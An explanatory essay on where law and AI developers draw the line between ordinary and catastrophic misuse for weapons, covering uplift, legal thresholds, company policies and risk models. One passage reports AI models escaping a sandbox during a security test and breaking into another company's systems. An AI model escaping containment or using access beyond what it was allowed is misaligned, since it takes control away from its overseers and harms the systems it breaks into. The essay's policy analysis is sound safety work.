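# Ordinary and catastrophic misuse of AI: where the line lies for weapons

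## What separates everyday harm from catastrophe

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A fraudster might ask a chatbot to remove the clumsy phrasing that used to warn people off scam messages, while someone else might ask for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. The same company may have to stop both. But the fraudster's victims lose money one at a time, and banks, police and courts have long experience with such losses, whereas a working weapon could fill every hospital in a region at once.

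*Ordinary misuse* is harmful use of AI that causes no more damage per incident than police, insurers and hospitals already handle. *Catastrophic misuse* is deliberate use of AI that contributes to mass casualties or comparable damage in one incident. The exact threshold varies by definition. Two US state laws set it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

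The words "per incident" matter because ordinary harm can add up to more than a single disaster would cost. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites 859,532 complaints of internet crime to the FBI in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 a complaint. For cybercrime worldwide, with or without AI, it uses an estimate of roughly $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Ordinary harm can also be severe for the victim. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent.

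Analysts can count fraud cases each year, although the records are incomplete, partly because embarrassed victims don't report them. There is no such count for AI-enabled biological attacks because none had happened as of February 2026, when the news site Transformer surveyed the field in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence instead: tests of models, trials in which volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks, the history of earlier attacks, and expert judgement. Even the trials are legally constrained, because a study that came too close to real weapons work could breach national law or a weapons treaty.

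Policy differs for the same reason. A government can respond to fraud after it happens and learn from each case. The bank refunds the customer, prosecutors bring charges, and the AI company closes the account and adjusts its filters. But policy on weapons of mass casualties has to prevent the first case, so precautions must come earlier and rest on weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Rules that come too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

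### Uplift

Much of the argument depends on *uplift*, meaning how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as internet search. Suppose 100 people attempt a difficult laboratory task with a search engine, and 10 succeed. Another 100 of similar background attempt it with a search engine and a chatbot, and 15 succeed. The uplift is five percentage points or, as a ratio, 1.5. If 10 had succeeded in both groups, there would be no measured uplift, even if the chatbot's answers looked expert.

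Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio, which they write as

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

where HAI is the performance of people with AI and H the performance of people without it. The ratio allows comparison between tasks with different scoring, but it hides the starting point. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives U = 5 and four more capable people per thousand. A rise from 10% to 15% gives only U = 1.5 and fifty more.

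If nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. (A zero from a small group needs care, though. If none of 20 people succeeds with search alone, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% or so, taking a 95% upper bound.)

The baseline also shifts over time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines it as other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search, open literature and community forums. Once last year's free chatbot counts as one of those tools, the evaluation measures only what a new model adds to it. Five successive releases with an uplift of 1.2 each would look modest individually but would together multiply performance by about 2.5. Bengio and colleagues raise the same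 worry about "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to that of existing technology.

It also matters who gets the help. A *novice* has little or no training in the relevant field, but studies and policies define the term differently. In the sample wording of *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, a novice may have an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and a budget of about 15,000 dollars. Novice uplift would increase the number of possible attackers by letting more people do what trained people can already do. *Expert uplift* lets already skilled people do what they could not do before, or work much faster, which would raise the worst harm that a few of them could cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, describes the danger of non-experts creating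 existing weapons and of experts creating novel ones.

Researchers still disagree about which group gains more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. An attacker's capability also depends on more than knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A novice with a long-term sponsor and a rented building poses a different problem from a novice in a bedroom, and a trial that recruits "novices" without specifying the other five attributes doesn't show which of the two its results apply to.

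AI can help a person describe a laboratory procedure without helping them carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the first kind of help knowledge-based uplift and the second "real uplift". The gap between the two is widest for people without relevant expertise, which matters for concerns about novices.

### The stages of a weapon project

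Any project to build a weapon of mass casualties passes through much the same stages. Few people get past the first, intent, because most have no wish to kill strangers, and Transformer's reporting suggests that those who do rarely have deep expertise and resources as well. Planning comes next and is largely reading and thinking, so a chatbot is most obviously useful at this stage. Acquiring materials means dealing with suppliers, prices and export controls. Production takes equipment and practical skills, some of which people seldom learn from reading. Testing shows whether the weapon works, but it takes time and may attract attention. The last stage is delivery, getting the weapon to its victims, which is a separate problem from making it.

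Attackers must also avoid detection throughout, since every purchase, recruit and failed attempt gives the authorities another chance to catch them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that asking a human mentor for help carries a risk of exposure. A chatbot could reduce that risk by replacing the mentor, although a company that monitors its chatbot may notice the questions.

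A project must get through every stage, so the chances multiply. Anterola and colleagues calculate a cyberattack's probability of success by multiplying the probabilities for each phase, each conditional on success in the earlier phases. They apply the same structure to biological attacks but find too little evidence to fill in the numbers. As a hypothetical example, if someone who already had the intent had an even chance at each of the six remaining stages, the whole project would succeed about 1.6% of the time. If AI made planning certain to succeed, that figure would double to about 3.1%. But if the person had no way to get the materials, the chance of success would be zero with or without AI's help in planning.

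In an intermediate case, the chance of success at the production stage is 1% instead of 50%. Perfect planning still doubles the overall chance of success, but only from about 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. A study could truthfully report an uplift of 2 even though the danger had barely changed. History gives some support to this reasoning. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, decades of freely available bomb-making manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks, because the obstacle was execution.

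Improvements at several stages also multiply. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) responds to the objection that a biological AI model adds little danger unless it can transform the chain of steps on its own. It draws on a 2020 analysis by Sandberg and Nelson, in which easing several steps raises the chance of success by effectively shortening the chain. In the invented example, if AI raises three of the six stages from 50% to 80%, the project succeeds about 6.4% of the time, four times as often as before, although no single stage has become easy. Real projects can also retry failed stages. A 50% chance of success becomes 87.5% over three independent attempts, if the group has the money and escapes notice, so help in diagnosing a failure may be worth more than help in writing the original plan.

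Carter Musheno describes the same idea as ladders and gates in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The gate is the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what that actor already has, such as expertise, money, laboratories or materials, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. If a model adds the same three rungs for everyone, a well-equipped laboratory may reach the gate while a lone novice remains well short of it.

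### Which weapons, and which models

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks are the misuse threats flagged most prominently in the literature on advanced AI, according to Zhang. These threats do not get equal attention, partly because of how their damage grows.

Chemical and radiological weapons harm the people they reach, so the toll depends on how much material the attacker makes and spreads. A disease that passes from person to person has no such limit, because each victim can infect others far from the original release. Transformer cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs, who had never been exposed to it, in 1519 and 1520. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pandemic-scale threats among its concerns and calls for keeping such capabilities out of novices' hands. *Frontier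 AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that an international group of experts warned in April 2026 that AI is already lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. Others think that the need for equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still stops most novices.

Attacks on shared computer systems can also spread widely. Thousands of organisations may run the same software, so one undiscovered flaw can expose all of them, and an attack on a power grid or a hospital network can affect even people who don't use computers. Most hacking is still ordinary misuse. Hacking becomes catastrophic when a system that many people depend on fails all at once and stays down.

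Hacking also has fewer physical stages, and CSIS says this is why the threat has moved faster here than in biology. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their isolated environment during an internal security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident showed how much of a cyberattack AI can now carry out without a person at each step, though it was not misuse, since nobody had told the models to attack the company.

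Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. Much of the difficulty in building them is physical. A chatbot can explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply enriched uranium, precision manufacturing or specialised facilities. According to CSIS, the more realistic concern is that AI might fill gaps in technical knowledge for states that already have scientists and a civilian nuclear industry, which would be expert uplift on a national scale.

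Most knowledge in biology and computer security is *dual use*, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Studying how a virus infects cells helps vaccine developers, and finding a software flaw is the first step towards fixing it. A model that refused all such questions would obstruct a few people who intend harm but fail many more who have legitimate reasons to ask.

The concern also extends to *biological design tools*, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or propose proteins, genomes or other molecules. Transformer's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, a tool for predicting protein structures, and could make little of the results. Because their output is hard to interpret, such tools have mattered mainly to specialists, but that may change as chatbots become able to operate them and explain the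 results in plain language.

A *safeguard* is a measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse, run classifiers that block suspicious requests, and vet users before granting access. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, also counts measures outside the model, such as DNA suppliers checking who orders what. Those outside checks matter most for *open-weight models*, which developers cannot monitor or withdraw because anyone can download the parameters. A user can retrain a downloaded model until it no longer refuses. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds, safeguards on a closed model provide protection for roughly that long before a comparable model is available without them.

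How worried to be, and what to do about it, depends on the answers to four questions. Where does ordinary misuse end and catastrophic misuse begin? What lowers the barrier to a weapon, given everything else that a project needs? Which capabilities of a model matter most? When AI makes an attack cheaper, who has to spend more, the attacker or the defenders?

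## Where laws and AI developers draw the line

The figure of 50 people comes from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law covers developers of *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

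The law is built around the term *catastrophic risk*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill in the month it passed, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

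- helping someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a CBRN weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's definition excludes information that anyone can already get in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer is therefore not answerable for a chatbot that repeats a public textbook, but it can't defend itself by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This stops the baseline of already available information from rising with each new model. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not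 materially contribute to that harm, and falls in share prices. If those falls counted, a minor attack on a large listed company could pass $1 billion in lost share value alone.

The casualty threshold changed several times. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. Early drafts of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, as did New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) when the state legislature first passed it in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December with amendments that brought it into line with California. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the two definitions of catastrophic risk are now identical. The amendments lowered New York's threshold and also loosened its test of causation by dropping the requirement that the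 harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A large city's hospitals can treat 50 injured people after a train crash, so the number is probably best understood as a legal trigger rather than an estimate of what emergency services can handle.

Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither law forbids a company to build a model that poses such a risk. In California, the penalty for a breach can reach $1 million. Gluck points out that neither law prescribes particular tests. The laws define how much harm counts as catastrophic, but each company must work out which capabilities could lead to it.

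The European Union's rules set no comparable threshold for deaths. The EU's AI Act defines *systemic risk* by the reach of the most capable models and their possible effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For weapons and cyberattacks, the code covers models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the damage they can do. Harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, has no counterpart in SB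 53. The Act separately requires serious incidents to be reported, and a single death can qualify.

### Why developers measure help to non-experts

Companies have to decide whether to release a model before it has caused any deaths, so they set most of their own thresholds by what a model can do rather than by a number of casualties. In 2023, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a published safety policy with such thresholds. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one.

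The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares several ways of setting a threshold. A *risk threshold* is a number for the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a hypothetical 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. This is the most direct measure of what people fear, but it requires probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably. An *outcome-based threshold* starts from a scenario, such as a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon, and the developer tests how much the model would help that person succeed. The results relate to real harm if the scenario is realistic. A *capability threshold* is an ability that would be dangerous in such a scenario, and developers can test for it more easily than they can estimate a risk.

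The Forum also lists *compute thresholds*, which depend on how much computing power was used to train a model. They are easy to apply but reveal little about a model's abilities in biology, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much information about viruses they can provide. SB 53 uses a threshold of this type, $10^{26}$ operations, so a small specialised model could help with a weapon and still not be covered by the law.

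Capability thresholds became the most common type for biology because they are a better proxy for risk than computing power and easier to measure than risk itself. The Forum found that the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all use variations of the same test, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The reasoning is that expertise has been one of the main barriers, and a model that can troubleshoot a procedure or give specialist instruction might remove it for many people at once, since there are far more science graduates than experienced virologists.

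Several companies also watch for help to experts, but the Forum found full agreement only on help to people with little skill. It also cautions that information may not be enough for someone without a laboratory or materials. In its view, a model that crosses the non-expert threshold needs further assessment or stronger safeguards, but crossing it does not show that an attack has become likely.

### The wording of the thresholds

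The table below paraphrases the main thresholds. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026. Anthropic labels its chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and they come from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

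| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1, non-novel weapons | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and then deploying, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Developing and deploying a novel weapon without the world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
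| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or no human at all | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Any attacker | Operating at greater scale, through automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
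| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Any attacker, with little or no human work | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carrying out novel attacks from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Attackers with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in set scenarios |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Any attacker | High-impact cyberattacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" |

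Two models rated "High" by different companies may not be equally dangerous, because companies can define the label differently. OpenAI's High level applies when a person with basic technical training can create a known threat. When the Forum collected the texts in May 2025, Microsoft's High level covered both a person with some scientific education developing and delivering a known threat and an expert with a doctorate developing a novel one. OpenAI puts novel threats from experts under Critical.

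Developers also differ on the baseline they use to judge a model's help. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's thresholds of May 2025 used online resources from 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time. With a fixed year, small improvements add up instead of becoming part of the baseline. But the Forum worries that a fixed year may become too inflexible as other risks and defences change, and it regards the choice of baseline as an open question.

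Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, in May 2026. Anthropic (2026) says the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, the model must be able to substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists it lacks might number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon must be capable of consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

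This lowered the required harm from far worse than COVID-19 to about as bad. It arguably also raised the amount of help a model must provide, because a model that only doubled the team's speed might have counted as significant help under the old text but would not count as replacing a missing specialist under the new one.

Google DeepMind has also changed the wording of its biological threshold. In May 2025, the threshold was significant assistance that substantially increased a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The later wording, "additional expected harm", is closer to a risk threshold because expected harm is probability multiplied by damage.

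All these companies have in mind disasters much larger than one with 51 casualties. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and distinguishes this meaning in a footnote from the legal definition in SB 53. It covers that law in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

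The Responsible Scaling Policy has misuse thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks or for nuclear and radiological weapons. The compliance framework, as Anthropic describes it, has capability tiers for cyber offence and all four CBRN threats. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models the company uses internally.

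### Four invented cases

*A shooting.* A man uses a chatbot to help plan a shooting that kills 12 people. SB 53 does not cover it, partly because too few people died. The law would not apply even if he had killed 60, because a gun is not one of the listed weapons and the model did not act on its own. The company thresholds in the table and the four risks in the EU code do not cover the shooting either, but the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents might apply if investigators trace the deaths to the chatbot. The developer would handle the case under its ordinary usage rules, by closing the account and perhaps contacting the police. Under the definitions used here, the shooting is ordinary misuse because police and hospitals have the capacity to respond to it. The term does not mean that the harm to the victims was minor.

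*A thousand ransomware attacks.* A gang uses AI to lock the files of 1,000 small businesses and demand payment, causing $1 million in damage to each and $1 billion in total. SB 53, however, requires more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and each attack falls far below that. A lawyer could argue that an automated campaign is one incident, since the definition does not specify where an incident ends. The lawyer would also have to show that the total exceeded $1 billion and that the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

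OpenAI's High threshold for cyber is a better fit because it concerns removing bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale. The EU code also mentions the scaling of attacks. A company might therefore have good reason to restrict a model even if its only effect so far has been a lot of ordinary misuse.

If a criminal directed an AI system step by step through an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients died, it would be catastrophic misuse by almost any everyday standard. SB 53 would not cover it, even though more than 50 people died in a single incident, because the law counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The deaths might have qualified if the criminal had given a single instruction and left the AI to carry out the attack unsupervised. The vetoed SB 1047 had a broader clause, which included models that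 gave precise instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure.

The EU code covers the hospital case as cyber offence against a critical system. Whether OpenAI's framework covers it depends on what the model could have done for other attackers. If the criminal was highly skilled and used the model only for routine coding, the model might remain below the High threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the case falls under Anthropic's compliance framework. Of the four cases, this one shows the largest gap in the state laws, because a person is usually in charge when someone misuses AI.

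Suppose a chemistry graduate uses a chatbot's help to try to poison a crowd, but the toxin does not work and nobody is hurt. A developer in California would probably have no incident to report under SB 53. The Assembly Committee notes that legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. But the term *catastrophic risk* covers possible future harm. If the model gave expert-level help that was not publicly available, and a working toxin could have harmed more than 50 people, the developer should consider the plot as evidence in its next assessment.

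A model crosses CB-1 or OpenAI's High threshold if it can give the help they describe, whether or not anyone succeeds with it, and the EU code's concern with lower barriers works in a similar way. The main advantage of capability thresholds over casualty figures is that near misses count. But the failure is hard to interpret. The chatbot may have given poor advice, in which case the model may be below the threshold, or it may have given good advice to someone who was clumsy in the laboratory. And if the toxin could only have poisoned one household, it would lack the "serious potential for catastrophic damages" that CB-1 requires.

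### The case for earlier warning levels

None of the thresholds in the table specifies an amount of help in numbers. They rely on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which the Frontier Model Forum accepts require developers to use judgement and make companies' results hard to compare. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who complete a difficult stand-in task from 2% to 4%. One company could judge the increase significant because the share doubled, while another using the same threshold could judge it insignificant because only two more people in a hundred succeeded.

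Better access to the evidence does not always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different threshold, for models that speed up AI research. METR had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

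Critics also say that the lines come too late. They argue that trials have to stop well short of a real weapon, so all the evidence concerns parts of the process. A company needs a strong case that those parts add up to a complete weapon to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold like CB-2, but it needs only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that the model hasn't. Over many decisions, this biases companies towards finding that models haven't crossed the threshold, even if everyone involved is honest.

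One proposal would keep the present thresholds as red lines and add intermediate warning levels before them. Each level would be tied to something the company can measure, such as how long participants in an uplift trial take to finish a task or how often an expert has to correct the model's work. To use a hypothetical figure, a company might commit to tighter access controls if a model halves the time that trained biologists need for a particular bottleneck. Because the company would choose the trigger before it saw the results, it would have less room to explain them away, and outsiders could check whether it had kept its word. Incomplete evidence would then be enough to justify limited precautions, and a company that took none would have to explain why.

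Developers can reply that they already take precautions when they are unsure. In 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model without having established that they were required, and in 2026 it added safeguards against novel weapons for a model it judged to be below CB-2. It also took precautions over its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum adds that several companies have tiers that trigger safeguards well before a risk becomes intolerable.

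The precautions are real, but they depend on what the company chooses at the time. A competitor with the same test results could take no precautions without breaking any promise. Anthropic's promises have also become more conditional. Since version 3.0, its policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

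Intermediate levels also have difficulties. Time saved in a trial is still only a proxy for an attack, and a trigger set too low would block legitimate biologists for little gain in safety. In 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for each next level in advance, saying that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete groups. But it had used a similar idea in 2024, when it turned a threshold for autonomous capabilities into a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards. Its current policy says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for automated research, but does not suggest them for chemical and biological weapons. The proposal for warning levels does not specify what the levels should be.

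## How a lower skill barrier changes the risk in theory

Thresholds for help to non-experts rest on an argument about numbers: if more people are able to build a weapon, an attack becomes more likely. How much more likely depends on how many people want to attack, how many of them try, and how often they fail for reasons that have nothing to do with skill. A simple formula combines these:

$$\lambda = N \times a \times s \times p$$

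- *N* is the number of people with intent, meaning those who would like to cause mass casualties.
- *a* is the share of them who try in a given year.
- *s* is the share of those who try who have the skill, counting any help they get.
- *p* is the chance that a skilled attempt succeeds, given the problems of materials, detection and delivery.

The result, λ (lambda), is the average number of successful attacks per year. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, and over ten years it is $1 - e^{-10\lambda}$. When λ is small, the one-year chance is almost equal to λ. Expected harm per year is λ multiplied by the damage per attack.

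The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 people have the intent and 1% of them try each year, for ten attempts a year. If 1% of those who try have the skill, there is one skilled attempt per decade. If 10% of skilled attempts succeed, there is one successful attack per century, so λ = 0.01. The chance of an attack is about 1% in any year and about 10% over a decade.

If AI raises the skilled share from 1% to 5% and changes nothing else, λ becomes 0.05. The chance of an attack rises to about 5% a year and 39% over a decade, even though nobody has become more violent and 95% of those who try still lack the skill.

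Because the terms multiply, a fivefold fall in the share of people who try would cancel this increase exactly. A defence that cut the success rate of skilled attempts from 10% to 2% would do the same.

### Equal averages, different risks

A million frauds of $1,000 each cost $1 billion. A 1% chance of an attack that does $100 billion in damage has the same expected cost.

But the total for fraud hardly varies from year to year. If the frauds are independent, chance moves their number by about a thousand either way, or 0.1%, and banks can budget for that. The attack costs nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the remaining one. An insurer that collected $1 billion a year to cover it would be $99 billion short if the attack came in the first year.

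A single enormous attack also leaves no later cases to prevent once it has happened. A bank, by contrast, that notices a new kind of fraud after the first 10,000 of a million cases can still prevent many of the rest.

Ten years without an attack are also only weak evidence that AI hasn't made the risk five times worse. In the example above, the chance of a decade with no attack is 90% when λ is 0.01 and 61% when λ is 0.05.

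### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

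Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, and each explanation would have spread the secret further. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but some of the physicists who lost their jobs would have guessed the reason. It could have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists or people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities.

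Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the tiny fraction of people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He argues that among billions of people with very different characters and circumstances, a few will be willing to do almost anything, and ordinary policing cannot reliably stop every one of them. Once a technology is destructive enough and easy enough to use, somebody in that group will have it.

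How easy an attack must be to threaten civilisation depends on how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people can build a bomb of a few kilotons in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from one release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The number of successful attacks could be the same in both worlds, but a single successful biological attack would be enough to destroy civilisation.

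In the thought experiment, the materials are in every home and the device needs no testing, so a person needs little more than the wish to use it. An AI system that explains laboratory work removes far fewer obstacles. In the formula, it mainly raises *s*. Bostrom calls it an open question whether a technology as bad as easy nukes is waiting to be discovered, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none is.

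His point about timing applies even if AI removes only some of the obstacles. Treaties and policing systems take years to build, but there could be only hours or days of warning before someone misuses a newly discovered danger. Defences may therefore need to be in place beforehand. He considers a general remedy, surveillance good enough to stop almost any individual, but this could enable tyranny, and he does not conclude that it would be worth the risk. He also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories.

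### Skill and restraint

Causing destruction on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the two tend not to occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the discipline to acquire such skills. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the ability of a trained virologist without the years of training that filter out most people like him.

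Suppose that 1% of the public has the skill, but only 0.1% of those who try have it, because most skilled people want to do other things with their lives. With the other numbers from the example, λ is 0.001, or an average of one success every thousand years. If AI then gives the skill to 5% of people regardless of temperament, λ rises to 0.05, a fiftyfold increase in risk from a fivefold increase in the skilled share of the public.

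Amodei worries about a model that does more than supply facts a person could look up. It would guide someone through a process lasting weeks or months and help whenever something went wrong, much as technical support helps a person who doesn't understand computers.

One objection to a link between skill and restraint is that many known terrorists were fairly well educated. Amodei replies that this is expected if attacks are difficult, since only capable people succeed and become known. He points to school shootings, which take little skill and are committed by people with little skill. His reply answers the objection but does not show how strong the link is. The link also has exceptions, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had both intent and trained scientists.

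Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, comes close to assuming the opposite. His *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He estimates that each year about 0.3 in a million biologists with a laboratory doctorate would try to make a virus for this purpose, compared with 0.03 in a million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. He reasons that biologists are more aware of the option and that people who expect to succeed are more likely to try.

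Both could be right. A loner may be more likely than a biologist to want to kill people but less likely to think of using a virus. If so, the skill barrier is only part of what protects the public from him, and AI could also make him more likely to consider a virus by making the idea seem practical. Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate for science graduates in his scenario with advanced AI. The numbers are very uncertain, however, and his 90% range for the biologists runs from 0.03 to 3 per million.

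### Intent, patience and simpler weapons

David Manheim, the founder of a research group on catastrophic risks, thinks people should begin by asking why there is so little terrorism. He told Transformer that most people don't want to do it: "They're busy." The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, concludes that having the skills to make a weapon doesn't necessarily mean wanting to make one.

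Biologists' peaceful record is good evidence that skilled people rarely have the intent to kill, but weaker evidence about everyone else. It fits Amodei's argument rather well, since he also believes that biologists have little wish to kill. The risk from lowering the skill barrier depends on how many unskilled people would try if they thought they could succeed, and the record cannot show that.

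Persistence may be as large an obstacle as skill. Righetti combined terrorist case studies with a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate how long would-be attackers keep going. He estimates that 32% of those willing to spend a month on a biological weapon would spend three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. The survey's median estimate of a science graduate's chance of making a virus was 0.8% after three months of work and 7% after a year. Combining these estimates, he finds that people who work for at least six months account for about 85% of the graduates' expected successes.

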